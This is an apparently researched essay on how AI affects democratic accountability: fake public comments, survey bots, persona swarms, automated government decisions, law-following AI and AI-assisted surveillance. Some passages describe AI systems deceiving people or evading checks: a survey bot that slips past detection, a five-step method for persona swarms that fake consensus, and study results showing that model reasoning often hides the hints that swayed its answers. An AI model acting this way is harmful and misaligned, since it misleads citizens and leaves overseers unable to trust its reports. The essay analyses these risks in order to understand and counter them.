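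The audit doesn't depend on the scanner's software, so it can catch tampering by an AI-assisted intruder as well as an ordinary bug. But it works only if officials keep the ballots secure. Earlier in 2026 the FBI seized materials from the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia, and NPR reports that some election officials worried about further seizures. If someone outside the election office takes the ballots before an audit, the audit can no longer settle a dispute over the result. Also, only some states require audits of this kind.

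Decentralized counting also protects American elections, because thousands of local offices run them with different staff and equipment. An intruder who wants to change a national result has to get into many of these offices, or guess correctly which few will decide it. Citizenship checks, however, are becoming more centralized. Every state that uses the Department of Homeland Security's SAVE system relies on the same federal data, and the department has had to correct information it gave to at least five of them. An error in that data can affect voters across the country even if no one breaks into the system.

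An incumbent can lose even an election he has tilted heavily in his favor. In "How Aspiring Autocrats Exit", Javier Corrales and Susan Stokes find that defeat at the polls is the most common way aspiring autocrats lose power. Corrales told Gultasli in *Prof. Corrales* that these elections are often "incredibly rigged" but still leave room for competition. The opposition usually wins by bringing in many new voters and uniting behind fewer candidates. Impeachment has a much poorer record and sometimes leaves the leader stronger.

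Corrales and Stokes looked for cases in which someone had stopped a backsliding leader, so their finding shows that opponents can win, but not how often they do. Corrales accepts that the obstacles can become insurmountable, but he thinks oppositions tend to give up well before that point, and that incumbents encourage them to. Exaggerated warnings that AI has already made elections meaningless could also encourage oppositions to give up.

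The number of wrongful removals also understates how much registration matters to an opposition that depends on a surge of first-time voters, because those voters must get onto the rolls quickly. Newly naturalized citizens are among the people SAVE is most likely to flag by mistake, and someone who first registers in October has little time to prove the database wrong.

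## Public comment, petitions and debate between elections

Between elections, people mostly use writing to tell officials what they want. They email legislators, sign petitions, complain to councils and comment on proposed rules. US federal agencies usually have to consider those comments before they decide on a rule. These channels support vertical accountability because they show officials what voters might punish at the next election.

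### Why effort counted

Writing to an official used to take time. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell, explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that legislators could therefore judge from letters how much an issue mattered to constituents, especially when several made the same points.

Suppose writing to a legislator takes an hour. If she gets 100 letters, she knows that at least 100 people cared enough to spend an hour writing. If a chatbot cuts the work to a minute, people with only a mild preference will write too. She may now get 2,000 letters, all lawful and sincere, and she can't tell which 100 came from people who would have spent the hour. She has learned that more people hold the view, but she can no longer judge how strongly they hold it.

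Good writing also used to suggest that the writer understood the issue. In *Whose voice counts*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people draft public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing easier for people at every level of education. Comments written with it were rated higher in quality, but the writers understood the policy no better. An official who judges expertise by polish would overestimate how well many of these writers understand the policy.

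Petitions depend less on effort, since signing one takes seconds. Their weight comes from the number of different people who sign, so false identities threaten them more than fluent text does.

British public bodies already receive large amounts of sincere AI-written mail. A caseworker for a Labour MP said half the emails her office receives involve AI in some form, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said complaints used to be about two pages long and most are now about ten times that. Many concern missed bin collections or planning decisions, but chatbots tend to turn them into legal claims, sometimes citing another country's law. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to 'volume and complexity' of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a growing "wave" of such messages in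 Newport, Wales.

Staff recognize AI writing by its length, bullet points and stock phrases, so these accounts are impressions rather than measurements. They still show that the verification gap takes up officials' time even when nobody is trying to fool them.

### False comments, before and after chatbots

People were faking public opinion on a large scale before chatbots. In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 8.5 million to a secret campaign by broadband companies that wanted the rules repealed, and about 7.7 million to one college student in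 California who wanted to keep them.

The copying was easy to detect. Kreps and Kriner note that only 6% of the comments were unique and that seven texts accounted for 38% of the total.

In 2020 the researchers tested whether a language model could avoid this problem. Students wrote advocacy letters from the left and the right on six issues, and the researchers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write similar ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 state legislators. Overall, the response rates differed by 2%. The model's letters did slightly worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, and about as well as the students' on gun control, health and education. At least one legislator became suspicious of an email in which "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father.

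A reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, but it doesn't show that the letter changed a vote. Offices also had little reason in 2020 to suspect that AI had written the letters they received. They have more reason now, but the models also write far better.

The case that comes closest to showing an effect on a decision is from Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. Opponents had sent the board more than 20,000 emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Its agenda items usually get a handful of comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the agency contacted a small sample of the senders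 and got five replies. Two people confirmed their messages, and three said they knew nothing about theirs.

The evidence doesn't fully support that headline. It is unclear how the campaign used AI, and five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were false. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so many senders may have knowingly approved a message that someone else drafted. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Still, the vote would have been tied if one member had changed sides. The Sierra Club (2026) alleges that a similar campaign used residents' names without consent in the San Francisco Bay Area, but it has a stake in the dispute because it campaigns for electric appliances.

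In 2026 suspicious comments also appeared on a Labor Department proposal to make it easier for retirement plans to offer private equity and crypto. Close to 12,000 of roughly 47,000 comments followed one of five templates and arrived in nearly equal daily numbers for a week, according to The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call*. At least two carried the names of dead people. Nothing published so far shows that AI was involved, and repeated text exposed the campaign, as it had in 2017. A language model could have worded each comment differently at almost no cost, leaving investigators with only the names and the timing as evidence.

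Until September 2026, people could inflate the public comment count on the federal website Regulations.gov without writing the extra comments. The site asked anyone who attached a file how many people it represented, then added their answer, up to 999,999, to the count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a plan to change federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000.

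A large volume of comments alone is poor evidence that AI wrote them. *How Many Comments is a Lot* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) found that published comments rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025, an increase that started well before ChatGPT. A few very controversial proposals account for much of the total. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* ran the comments from two recent FCC proceedings through an AI detector and found very few that AI had written. One proceeding had only 61 comments, so the result is weak evidence about major political fights. The post discloses that Claude, a language model, wrote it.

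### What a filter can and can't do

An obvious response is to filter out the fakes. Suppose an agency receives 200,000 comments. Real people sent 20,000 of them, and the other 180,000 are synthetic, with no person behind them. A filter wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine comments and correctly rejects 90% of the synthetic ones:

20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 genuine comments rejected

180,000 × 0.10 = 18,000 synthetic comments accepted

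The filter silences 1,000 citizens and still passes 18,000 fakes alongside 19,000 real comments, so almost half of what the staff read is fake.

Now suppose that 30% of the real commenters support the proposal, while all of the fakes do.

| Filter | Citizens silenced | Fakes accepted | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 180,000 | 93% |
| Rejects 5% of genuine and 90% of synthetic comments | 1,000 | 18,000 | 64% |
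| Stricter: rejects 20% of genuine and 99% of synthetic comments | 4,000 | 1,800 | 37% |

With the first filter, the agency would still think that most people support a proposal that most real commenters oppose. The stricter filter gives a nearly accurate result but rejects comments from one in five real commenters. A sender can also defeat the first filter by sending ten times as many fakes, which would leave 180,000 of them after filtering.

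The 90% figure isn't especially pessimistic, since Kreps and Kriner reported that detectors of machine-written text could reach an accuracy of close to 90%. But these detectors estimate whether software wrote the text, and the agency needs to know whether a real person endorses it. A detector would flag a comment about bins that a British resident had a chatbot write for her, and it might miss a template written by a lobbyist and signed with a dead woman's name.

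### Surveys that AI can answer

Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings as mail becomes less informative. Online polls have a similar weakness. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood built an AI program that completes surveys by itself. Its answers were as coherent and plausible as a person's, and it evaded the checks meant to catch it. Westwood concludes that survey researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

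A small number of false answers can make a poll misleading. If 490 people support a proposal and 510 oppose it, 21 fake supporters are enough to reverse the majority. The motive may be financial rather than political, because many survey companies pay for completed answers. Someone running a bot for the money might answer more or less at random and hide a real majority by accident.

Westwood's experiment tested what a program can do and did not measure how many AI respondents are in today's polls. Pollsters can reduce the risk by mailing invitations to people chosen from a list of addresses, so that a bot can't simply sign up. This costs more, and the person invited could still let a chatbot answer.

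### Swarms of artificial personas

A campaign could try to change what citizens think their neighbors believe, rather than target officials or researchers through comments and surveys. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describes a swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work toward a shared goal, vary their wording, adapt to responses, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

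Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same message, which made them easier to detect. An operator could use a swarm to fabricate agreement more gradually, for example to make a town distrust its election office.

1. The agents map the town's online groups and learn the concerns and slang of each.
2. They join as a retired teacher, a veteran, a young parent and so on, and spend months discussing ordinary things.
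3. Each begins to voice the same doubt in its own words, and the others like the posts or reply with similar stories.
4. Real members see people in separate groups reaching the same conclusion and take it for independent agreement.
5. Some of them repeat the doubt, and the operator no longer has to do all the work.

The fourth step matters most because people often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Agreement is better evidence when people form their views independently, but one operator controls all the personas in a swarm, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single opinion.

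| Part of the threat | What researchers have observed | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content | In one state-backed campaign, AI use coincided with more articles and no detected loss of credibility | Swarms that automatically test millions of message variations |
| Running personas | Small models on ordinary computers can cheaply write political posts for invented people | Thousands of personas coordinating with little supervision |
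| Changing opinion | Language models have shifted firm beliefs in laboratory settings | Fabricated majorities that change beliefs or behavior across a society |
| Influencing other AI | The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network appears to publish mainly for the web crawlers that feed language models | Later models that repeat its stories as fact |

The main doubt is whether AI-run influence operations can reach an audience. During Russia's human-run 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI can overcome the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. It may, but making posts cheaper and faster doesn't by itself bring readers. A shortage of willing listeners also limits campaign chatbots.

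Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that, as of October 2026, there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, with people supplying strategy and local knowledge while AI handles volume and translation. Their study concerns Africa, where only about 36% of people used the internet in 2025, which limits how many a swarm could reach directly. But those online include many journalists, civil servants and politicians, who may mistake a fake consensus on social media for national opinion and spread it by radio.

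A swarm could also do harm after it is exposed. Once people know that such accounts exist, they can dismiss a real opponent as a bot, much as politicians exploit the existence of deepfakes to dismiss real recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

### Narrower arguments and firmer opinions

Even without a hostile operator, millions of people who get help from a few similar models may make the same arguments. *DOCKET* (2026), which links 42.3 million public comments to federal rules and agencies' responses, provides some evidence. It includes a test that asks language models how a rule should change and compares their answers with real commenters' arguments. The models mostly made points that government and industry commenters had made. They rarely made points raised by labor unions, advocates or individuals, even when told to take on a persona.

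A real person who tells a chatbot about her own job or illness will probably get a less generic comment. The risk is greatest for someone who only types "write a comment on this rule".

A standard formula for averages shows why shared arguments matter. Suppose n people estimate what a rule will cost, and the correlation between any two people's errors is k. Their average is then about as reliable as that of this many independent people:

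n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × k)

If 1,000 people's errors on a question of fact have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their opinions together provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones. An agency could easily mistake this for a thousand opinions' worth of evidence if the commenters all relied on the same chatbot's reasoning. When people are stating a preference, such as wanting a park, all 1,000 still count even if they give the same reason.

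People who never use a chatbot still read AI-generated text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, 29.5% of pages on .com addresses contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with 5.8% on .gov addresses. But the fair comparison for an AI-assisted public comment is often a form letter, and thousands of copies of the same letter contain only one argument.

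Assistants may also harden people's opinions by agreeing with them. Developers train models partly on users' ratings, and people tend to like answers that match their views, so a model can learn to agree with whoever is asking. For example, a resident who asks whether a housing project will ruin the neighborhood might get a list of reasons it will, while a neighbor who asks whether it will help gets a list of benefits. Both could become more certain of their views while believing they had consulted a neutral source.

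It is unclear whether this happens often enough to affect politics. Finding out would take studies that follow people through months of ordinary use. Chatbots don't agree with everything, as the Brennan Center's tests with election conspiracy theories showed. Hardening therefore seems to depend on how developers train an assistant, which they can change.

### The case for letting AI help

A ban on AI-written comments would shut out people who have something to say but struggle with official English. Companies and trade associations have long dominated federal rulemaking because they can pay specialists to read dense proposals. A free chatbot gives a tenant or a small farmer some of that help. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office takes the same view of freedom of information requests, which it oversees, and tells authorities that requests drafted by AI still count.

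*DOCKET* also finds that commenters engage with particular provisions and bring specialized knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrite a provision, they adopt commenters' wording in 11–26% of cases. These findings challenge the common belief that low-quality comments swamp the process.

However, Arsenault and Kreps warn that groups already well represented may use the new tools better than anyone else. In their experiment, AI helped people write but didn't help them understand, which supports half of the optimistic case. The strongest evidence for wider participation would be comments from first-time commenters, which agencies could identify by adding one question to the form asking whether the person has commented before.

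### Checking, sorting and choosing who speaks

The lightest identity check is a confirmation email. KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026) describes how the department introduced one in August 2026 after learning that about 42 of more than 17,500 comments on a data center's air permits might be fraudulent. The email gives people a chance to object if someone else has used their name and email address, but it won't stop a sender who creates new addresses.

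Stronger identity checks have greater drawbacks. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out that millions of people online lack identification, that hackers can take over verified accounts, and that dissidents and whistleblowers need anonymity. They suggest systems that confirm a user is a real person without revealing a name. Even a perfect system would not stop real people from using chatbots to write long, sincere letters.

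Agencies can also judge each argument once, however many people send it. US law doesn't require them to consider volume, and the Labor Department says it looks at the substance of comments, not their number. Under this approach, repeating an argument has little effect, although many distinct arguments would still take time to read. The approach suits elected boards less well, because their members have good reason to care how many voters object. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, is now reviewing how agencies handle comments. According to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*, the Conference's October 2026 notice mentions "algorithmic tools" but not AI specifically.

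Structured deliberation limits how people can take part in a debate. On Polis, which Taiwan used in 2015 to debate regulating Uber, people vote on short statements from other participants and can add their own, but can't reply to anyone. Software groups participants by how they vote and highlights statements that win support across groups. Posting the same view repeatedly gains little, but many fake accounts could vote to make an unpopular idea look like common ground, so the platform still needs identity checks.

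Randomly chosen panels are the hardest to flood, because nobody can volunteer for them. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly brought together 99 randomly chosen citizens, and its recommendations on abortion preceded the 2018 referendum that ended the constitutional ban. But the organizers gain influence over the agenda and the experts, and people who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline.

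A panel of 99 people is also unlikely to include the one engineer who knows that a proposed rule won't work in her factory, but an open comment process can reach her. So agencies would do better to use comments to find facts and panels to learn how ordinary people weigh those facts. *DOCKET* covers more than 17,000 proposed rules, so agencies could afford panels for only a few of them.

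## Government work done by AI and the accountability of the executive

Agency officials decide cases, write rules and carry out orders. They work for the executive, but they also restrain it, because a president or minister can do very little without them. If AI takes over much of their work, that restraint could weaken without anyone changing a law or dismissing a judge.

### How officials restrain the people they work for

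An official who receives an unlawful order can refuse it, delay it, or resign and say why. She can also keep records, testify about them later, or disclose them to the press or an inspector general. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) gives several reasons American officials sometimes do these things: the law forbids their bosses from punishing them for refusing to break it, a later administration could prosecute them for obeying, and they have moral and political commitments. Software has none of these motives unless its developers build in a substitute.

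| Check | What a human official can do | What happens when AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Decline an order she thinks is unlawful | The system carries out the order unless its designers made it refuse |
| Delay | Ask for written instructions or legal advice, which gives courts time to act | The system may finish before anyone can reach a judge |
| Resign | Alert the public and leave a post that the leader has to fill | Nothing comparable, although a supplier could withdraw its product |
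| Keep records | Write memos that show who knew what | The system can log every step, if the agency keeps the logs |
| Testify | Answer questions under oath | Investigators can read the logs and question the people who ran the system |
| Disclose | Tell the press or the legislature | The system guards the government's secrets by default |

The biggest loss from replacing government staff with AI may be disclosure. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because insiders spoke up. The people who commission and maintain government software could still do so, but there would be fewer of them than the staff it replaced.

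Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If software that never objects replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This calculation assumes that the officials decide independently, but in a real office one refusal may encourage others, or fear of dismissal may silence everyone.

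Legal penalties also depend on having a person to hold liable. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner who insulted a guard, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he would have no one to sue, because the system is not a "person" under that law, the medical staff were deceived, and the state has immunity. The example assumes a state with unusually strong immunity, such as Alabama, and lawmakers could close this gap by making the state liable for its software's actions.

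### Why automated decisions can escape review

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that human decisions can also be opaque, since a caseworker may act on intuition and write nothing down. They argue that AI is worse because it combines reasons that can't be verified, a very large number of decisions, and secrecy.

When an official explains why she denied a benefit, a lawyer can cross-examine her and compare her answers with other testimony. A language model can also produce an explanation, but nobody has a reliable way to confirm that it describes how the model reached its answer.

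The volume of AI decisions is a problem because appeals and audits developed around caseworkers who handle hundreds of decisions, while an AI system can make millions. At half an hour per case, checking a million decisions would take about 280 people a year.

Auditors can detect widespread errors by reviewing a random sample of decisions. If 2% of a million decisions are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of the errors, enough to reveal a problem. But sampling is bad at catching targeted abuse. If the system wrongly decides the cases of 50 of the president's critics, the same sample has only about a 5% chance of including even one of them. An auditor who suspects political targeting has to look up the likely victims' cases.

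Trade-secret law, privacy law and confidentiality clauses in contracts may prevent auditors from examining a model's code and training data. An agency could avoid much of this by insisting, before it signs a contract, that auditors have access.

### Whether a model's reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. He gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a planted hint, such as a sign that the user favored a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

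The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. An earlier study by other researchers found 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people, the rate across the models Young tested was 53.9%. That figure is the most worrying for government work, because a system could lean toward the answer a superior wants and give another reason for it.

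In a simple keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who loses a benefit will normally see only the final answer, so an appeals body should ask for the reasoning as well.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because Young found in related work that three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart. Exam questions with planted hints are also very different from real benefit claims. Some researchers argue that even incomplete written reasoning is useful for spotting misconduct. That seems right, since it can give an investigator a lead, but it can't replace sworn testimony.

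### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which predated generative AI, did enormous damage with simple automation and no opaque model. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used it to recover supposed welfare overpayments, some dating back to the 2010–11 financial year.

The system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight. Its flaw was spreading annual income evenly over the year.

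As an invented example, suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she correctly reports no income and receives A$500 each time. Her annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit stops at that income, the system concludes that she was never entitled to it:

13 × A$500 = A$6,500

It then adds the 10% recovery fee described in ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure*, which brings her bill to A$7,150, even though she owes nothing.

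She would also have had to prove the mistake herself. The department demanded explanations without first investigating discrepancies, according to a passage from the official inquiry in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). Many people never saw the demand because they had moved or had no reason to check their government inbox, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

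A judge found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people (Jenkins, 2021, *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds*). It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

Officials had several chances to stop the scheme. In 2014, the Department of Social Services had legal advice that averaging required new legislation, according to The New Daily (2023), but the scheme went ahead without new legislation. In 2017, after a public outcry, a government lawyer felt pressured to write heavily qualified advice, which officials then used to justify the scheme. In 2018, the department received advice that would have been "catastrophic" for it and left the document in draft.

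Outside oversight also failed when a deputy secretary misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation. Canberra Daily reports that a watchdog later judged this corrupt conduct but did not refer it to prosecutors, because too little of the evidence was admissible. According to a summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the inquiry's head, Catherine Holmes, also found that dishonesty and collusion had kept the scheme's lack of a legal basis hidden.

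*Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* attributes the scheme's end to a Federal Court ruling in late 2019. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone that November, and in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero.

It took longer to find out who had known what. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy (The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021)). Holmes's Royal Commission then obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses (Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023)). Its evidence led to the original settlement being set aside. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) deals with a new settlement,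 in a case that by then involved misfeasance in public office (the knowing or reckless abuse of official power).

Robodebt only partly fits the account by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The volume was a problem, but the formula was so simple that anyone who saw it could have spotted the mistake. The most important secrecy surrounded legal advice, not code. Human officials mostly failed to refuse, but investigators later used their documents and testimony to reconstruct what had happened. A department that gave the same work to AI agents might leave investigators fewer memos to read and fewer people to question.

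### AI in US federal agencies since 2025

What AI has done in American agencies differs greatly from what people have said it will do. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* quoted an official who was watching DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, as saying that the goal was "replacing the human workforce with machines". O'Keefe and colleagues cite this remark as a sign of eventual automation, but it describes an aim and comes from an unnamed observer.

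On his first day in office, President Trump repealed an order from the previous administration that required standardized AI safety evaluations. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memo that still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and manage "high-impact" uses. But it stressed speed and gave agencies until 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place, according to The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*.

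The law professor Michael Karanicolas writes in the essay that agencies were shedding a generation's worth of expertise in favor of automated systems. The essay is an opinion piece and doesn't show that AI chose whom to dismiss or successfully took over anyone's job. In May 2026, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter wrote that the most advanced AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

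SAVE, an automated system that matches records to check state voter rolls, is clearly in use. It resembles Robodebt more than an AI civil service, because in both cases the government acted on a weak match and left people to prove the computer wrong.

An agency that uses AI to draft or repeal rules still has to defend the result, because courts can set aside arbitrary or unlawful agency action. Karanicolas warns that one ruling against an AI-based enforcement action could cast doubt on years of other actions that relied on the same system. Staff cuts increase this risk because the people who leave are often those who would have noticed errors.

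### Why the executive may gain the most

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter start from the hypothesis that AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy prevents it. The executive has more tasks to automate and a single chain of command. Congress has hundreds of members who want different things, and courts have to wait for someone to bring a case.

AI could also apply a president's preferences to decisions he will never see. Today a president's wishes pass through many layers of staff, who interpret them differently and sometimes ignore them. A model given the same instructions in every office would follow his wishes much more consistently.

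Speed adds to the executive's advantage over the courts. Suppose an agency's software cancels 10,000 permits overnight. A judge may need days to hear even an urgent request to stop it, and by then the businesses have closed. Their owners can still seek compensation, but that is harder to win than an order stopping the cancellations, particularly from the federal government.

The other branches can use AI too. Legislative staff could search agency records faster, and judges could test an agency's technical claims without relying on its experts. These tools help only if the executive hands over the records, and they don't make a legislature willing to use them. Better software would not have changed the loyalties of the congressional majority in 2025, when V-Dem recorded the steep fall in legislative constraints on the president.

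### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One proposed remedy is to build an official's ability to refuse orders into the software. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents in sensitive government roles should refuse unlawful orders and refuse to carry out lawful ones by unlawful means, which they call law-following AI. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only when breaking it would get its boss into trouble.

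They suggest several ways to enforce this. The government could bar agents from sensitive jobs until they pass tests of whether they follow the law. Courts could cancel directives from agents that don't follow the law, and specialized chips could block uncertified agents from running.

Such a system might restrain a leader better than people do. In the earlier example, software replaced 15 of 20 officials. If that software recognizes and refuses 90% of unlawful orders, 10% get past it, and about 6% get past both it and the five remaining officials (0.10 × 0.59). With 20 human officials, the figure was 12%.

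But all 15 posts now depend on one system, so a mistaken reading of the law affects every one of them. Instead of having to win over 15 people, a leader needs only one technician to change the settings. The leader could also press the supplier to remove the limits, a possibility raised by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A refusal mechanism therefore needs protection from the officials it is supposed to restrain.

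### Who decides what is lawful

Models' skill at legal reasoning is no longer the main obstacle. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. It is harder to say whose view of the law an AI agent should follow when lawyers disagree, and every option has a serious drawback:

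- **Its own reading of the law.** The agent might reach a very unusual conclusion and act on it across the whole government.
- **A prediction of what a court would decide.** Many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore improper ways of escaping punishment, such as a bribed judge or a presidential pardon.
- **The executive's own lawyers.** The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. An agent that always accepted them would let him authorize almost anything by obtaining the right opinion.
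- **A human lawyer in every doubtful case.** This keeps people in charge, but gives up much of the speed that made the agent attractive.

An AI agent that followed the department's latest legal advice would have refused to start Robodebt in 2015, but could have continued it after the qualified advice of 2017.

Workshop participants also objected that people tolerate some laws partly because nobody enforces them perfectly, so an agent that never bends a rule could make old or badly drafted ones unbearable. Another of their objections was that giving AI systems legal duties of their own might draw attention away from the companies that build them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on what a person intended, which is hard to establish for software.

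These are good reasons to start with a short list of clear prohibitions. Forging a medical note to punish a prisoner is unlawful on any reasonable reading of the law, so an AI agent can refuse to do it without a theory of legal interpretation. The case for such rules is also stronger in government than in business. Workshop participants disagreed about how well lawsuits would control private companies, but few disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI less than it deters officials.

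### The case for automating more of the work

Unelected officials can also thwart voters. Suppose a party wins an election on a promise to close a program and passes the necessary law, but staff who dislike the policy delay the closure for two years. That delay weakens vertical accountability because voters didn't get the policy they chose. From the outside, it may look the same as a principled delay of an unlawful order. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter acknowledge that more obedient AI could make government more efficient and more responsive to elections.

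A law-following agent would distinguish unwelcome but lawful policies from unlawful ones better than many officials do, because it would carry out the former and refuse the latter. But nobody would soften an order that is lawful but cruel. Leaks like Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about surveillance would also be less likely, because leakers often break the law.

Robodebt is also evidence against an idealized view of the civil service, because officials went to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings. A model that refused to run the scheme after checking it against the 2014 advice would have served the public better.

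Automated work can leave better records than work done by caseworkers. A system can store the information it used, the version of the rules it applied and the instructions it received. An auditor can then rerun a case with one detail changed, such as the applicant's party registration, and see whether the decision changes. This test isn't possible with a caseworker, and it works even if the model's stated reasons are unreliable.

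Uniform mistakes are also easier to undo. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could cancel every debt based on it. If thousands of caseworkers had each made their own errors, someone would have had to reopen the files one at a time.

All of this depends on who controls the records. An executive that holds the only copy of the logs can delete them or refuse to let anyone rerun a case. Holmes's commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions by government agencies, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. That body would be much more useful if it received its own copy of the logs as the system produced them, before anyone in the agency had a reason to hide something.

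## Surveillance of citizens and opponents

Surveillance used to take so many officials that most governments could watch only a small part of the population. If AI does the reading and sorting, an incumbent can watch far more people. In the formal model, this raises c, the cost of opposing him, because organizers expect the police to find them.

Getting from data to harm takes five steps.

| Step | How governments did it without AI | What AI makes cheaper |
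|---|---|---|
| Collect or buy data | Informers, wiretaps, cameras, purchases from data brokers | Recognizing faces and transcribing calls |
| Join the data by person | Card indexes, then databases matched on names and numbers | Matching nicknames, photos and anonymous accounts |
| Search | Officers read files; computers looked for keywords | Reading everything for its meaning, in most languages |
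| Make a list of targets | Analysts chose suspects one at a time | Ranking millions of people by any description |
| Deter, charge or harass | Warnings, arrests, smears, lost jobs | Drafting charges and threats; arrests still take police |

The first two steps mostly predate language models, and the SAVE voter checks join records without them. AI makes the most difference to the third and fourth steps, which used to require people to read and judge the material.

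### How much labor surveillance used to take

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed a large workforce to watch a whole society by hand. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial informers, according to the German archive that keeps its 111 kilometers of files. The country had about 16.4 million inhabitants, or one staff member for every 180 people and one informer for every 87.

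Informers mattered because they reported what people said at work and at home, which nobody wrote down. Today phones and messaging services record much of it anyway. That still leaves the reading. Suppose a government collects 1,000 words a day from each of a million people:

1,000,000 × 1,000 = 1 billion words a day

Reading a billion words a day would take about 8,300 people working eight-hour shifts at 250 words a minute. A language model would do it for $1,000 a day, at an assumed price of $1 per million words.

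A language model can also search messages by meaning, not just by keyword. A keyword search for "protest" returns a message about protesting a parking ticket and misses "see you at the fountain at six, bring everyone". An officer can ask a language model in plain English to identify the people others consult before a demonstration and summarize each person's messages. The model will sometimes misread a joke or make up a connection.

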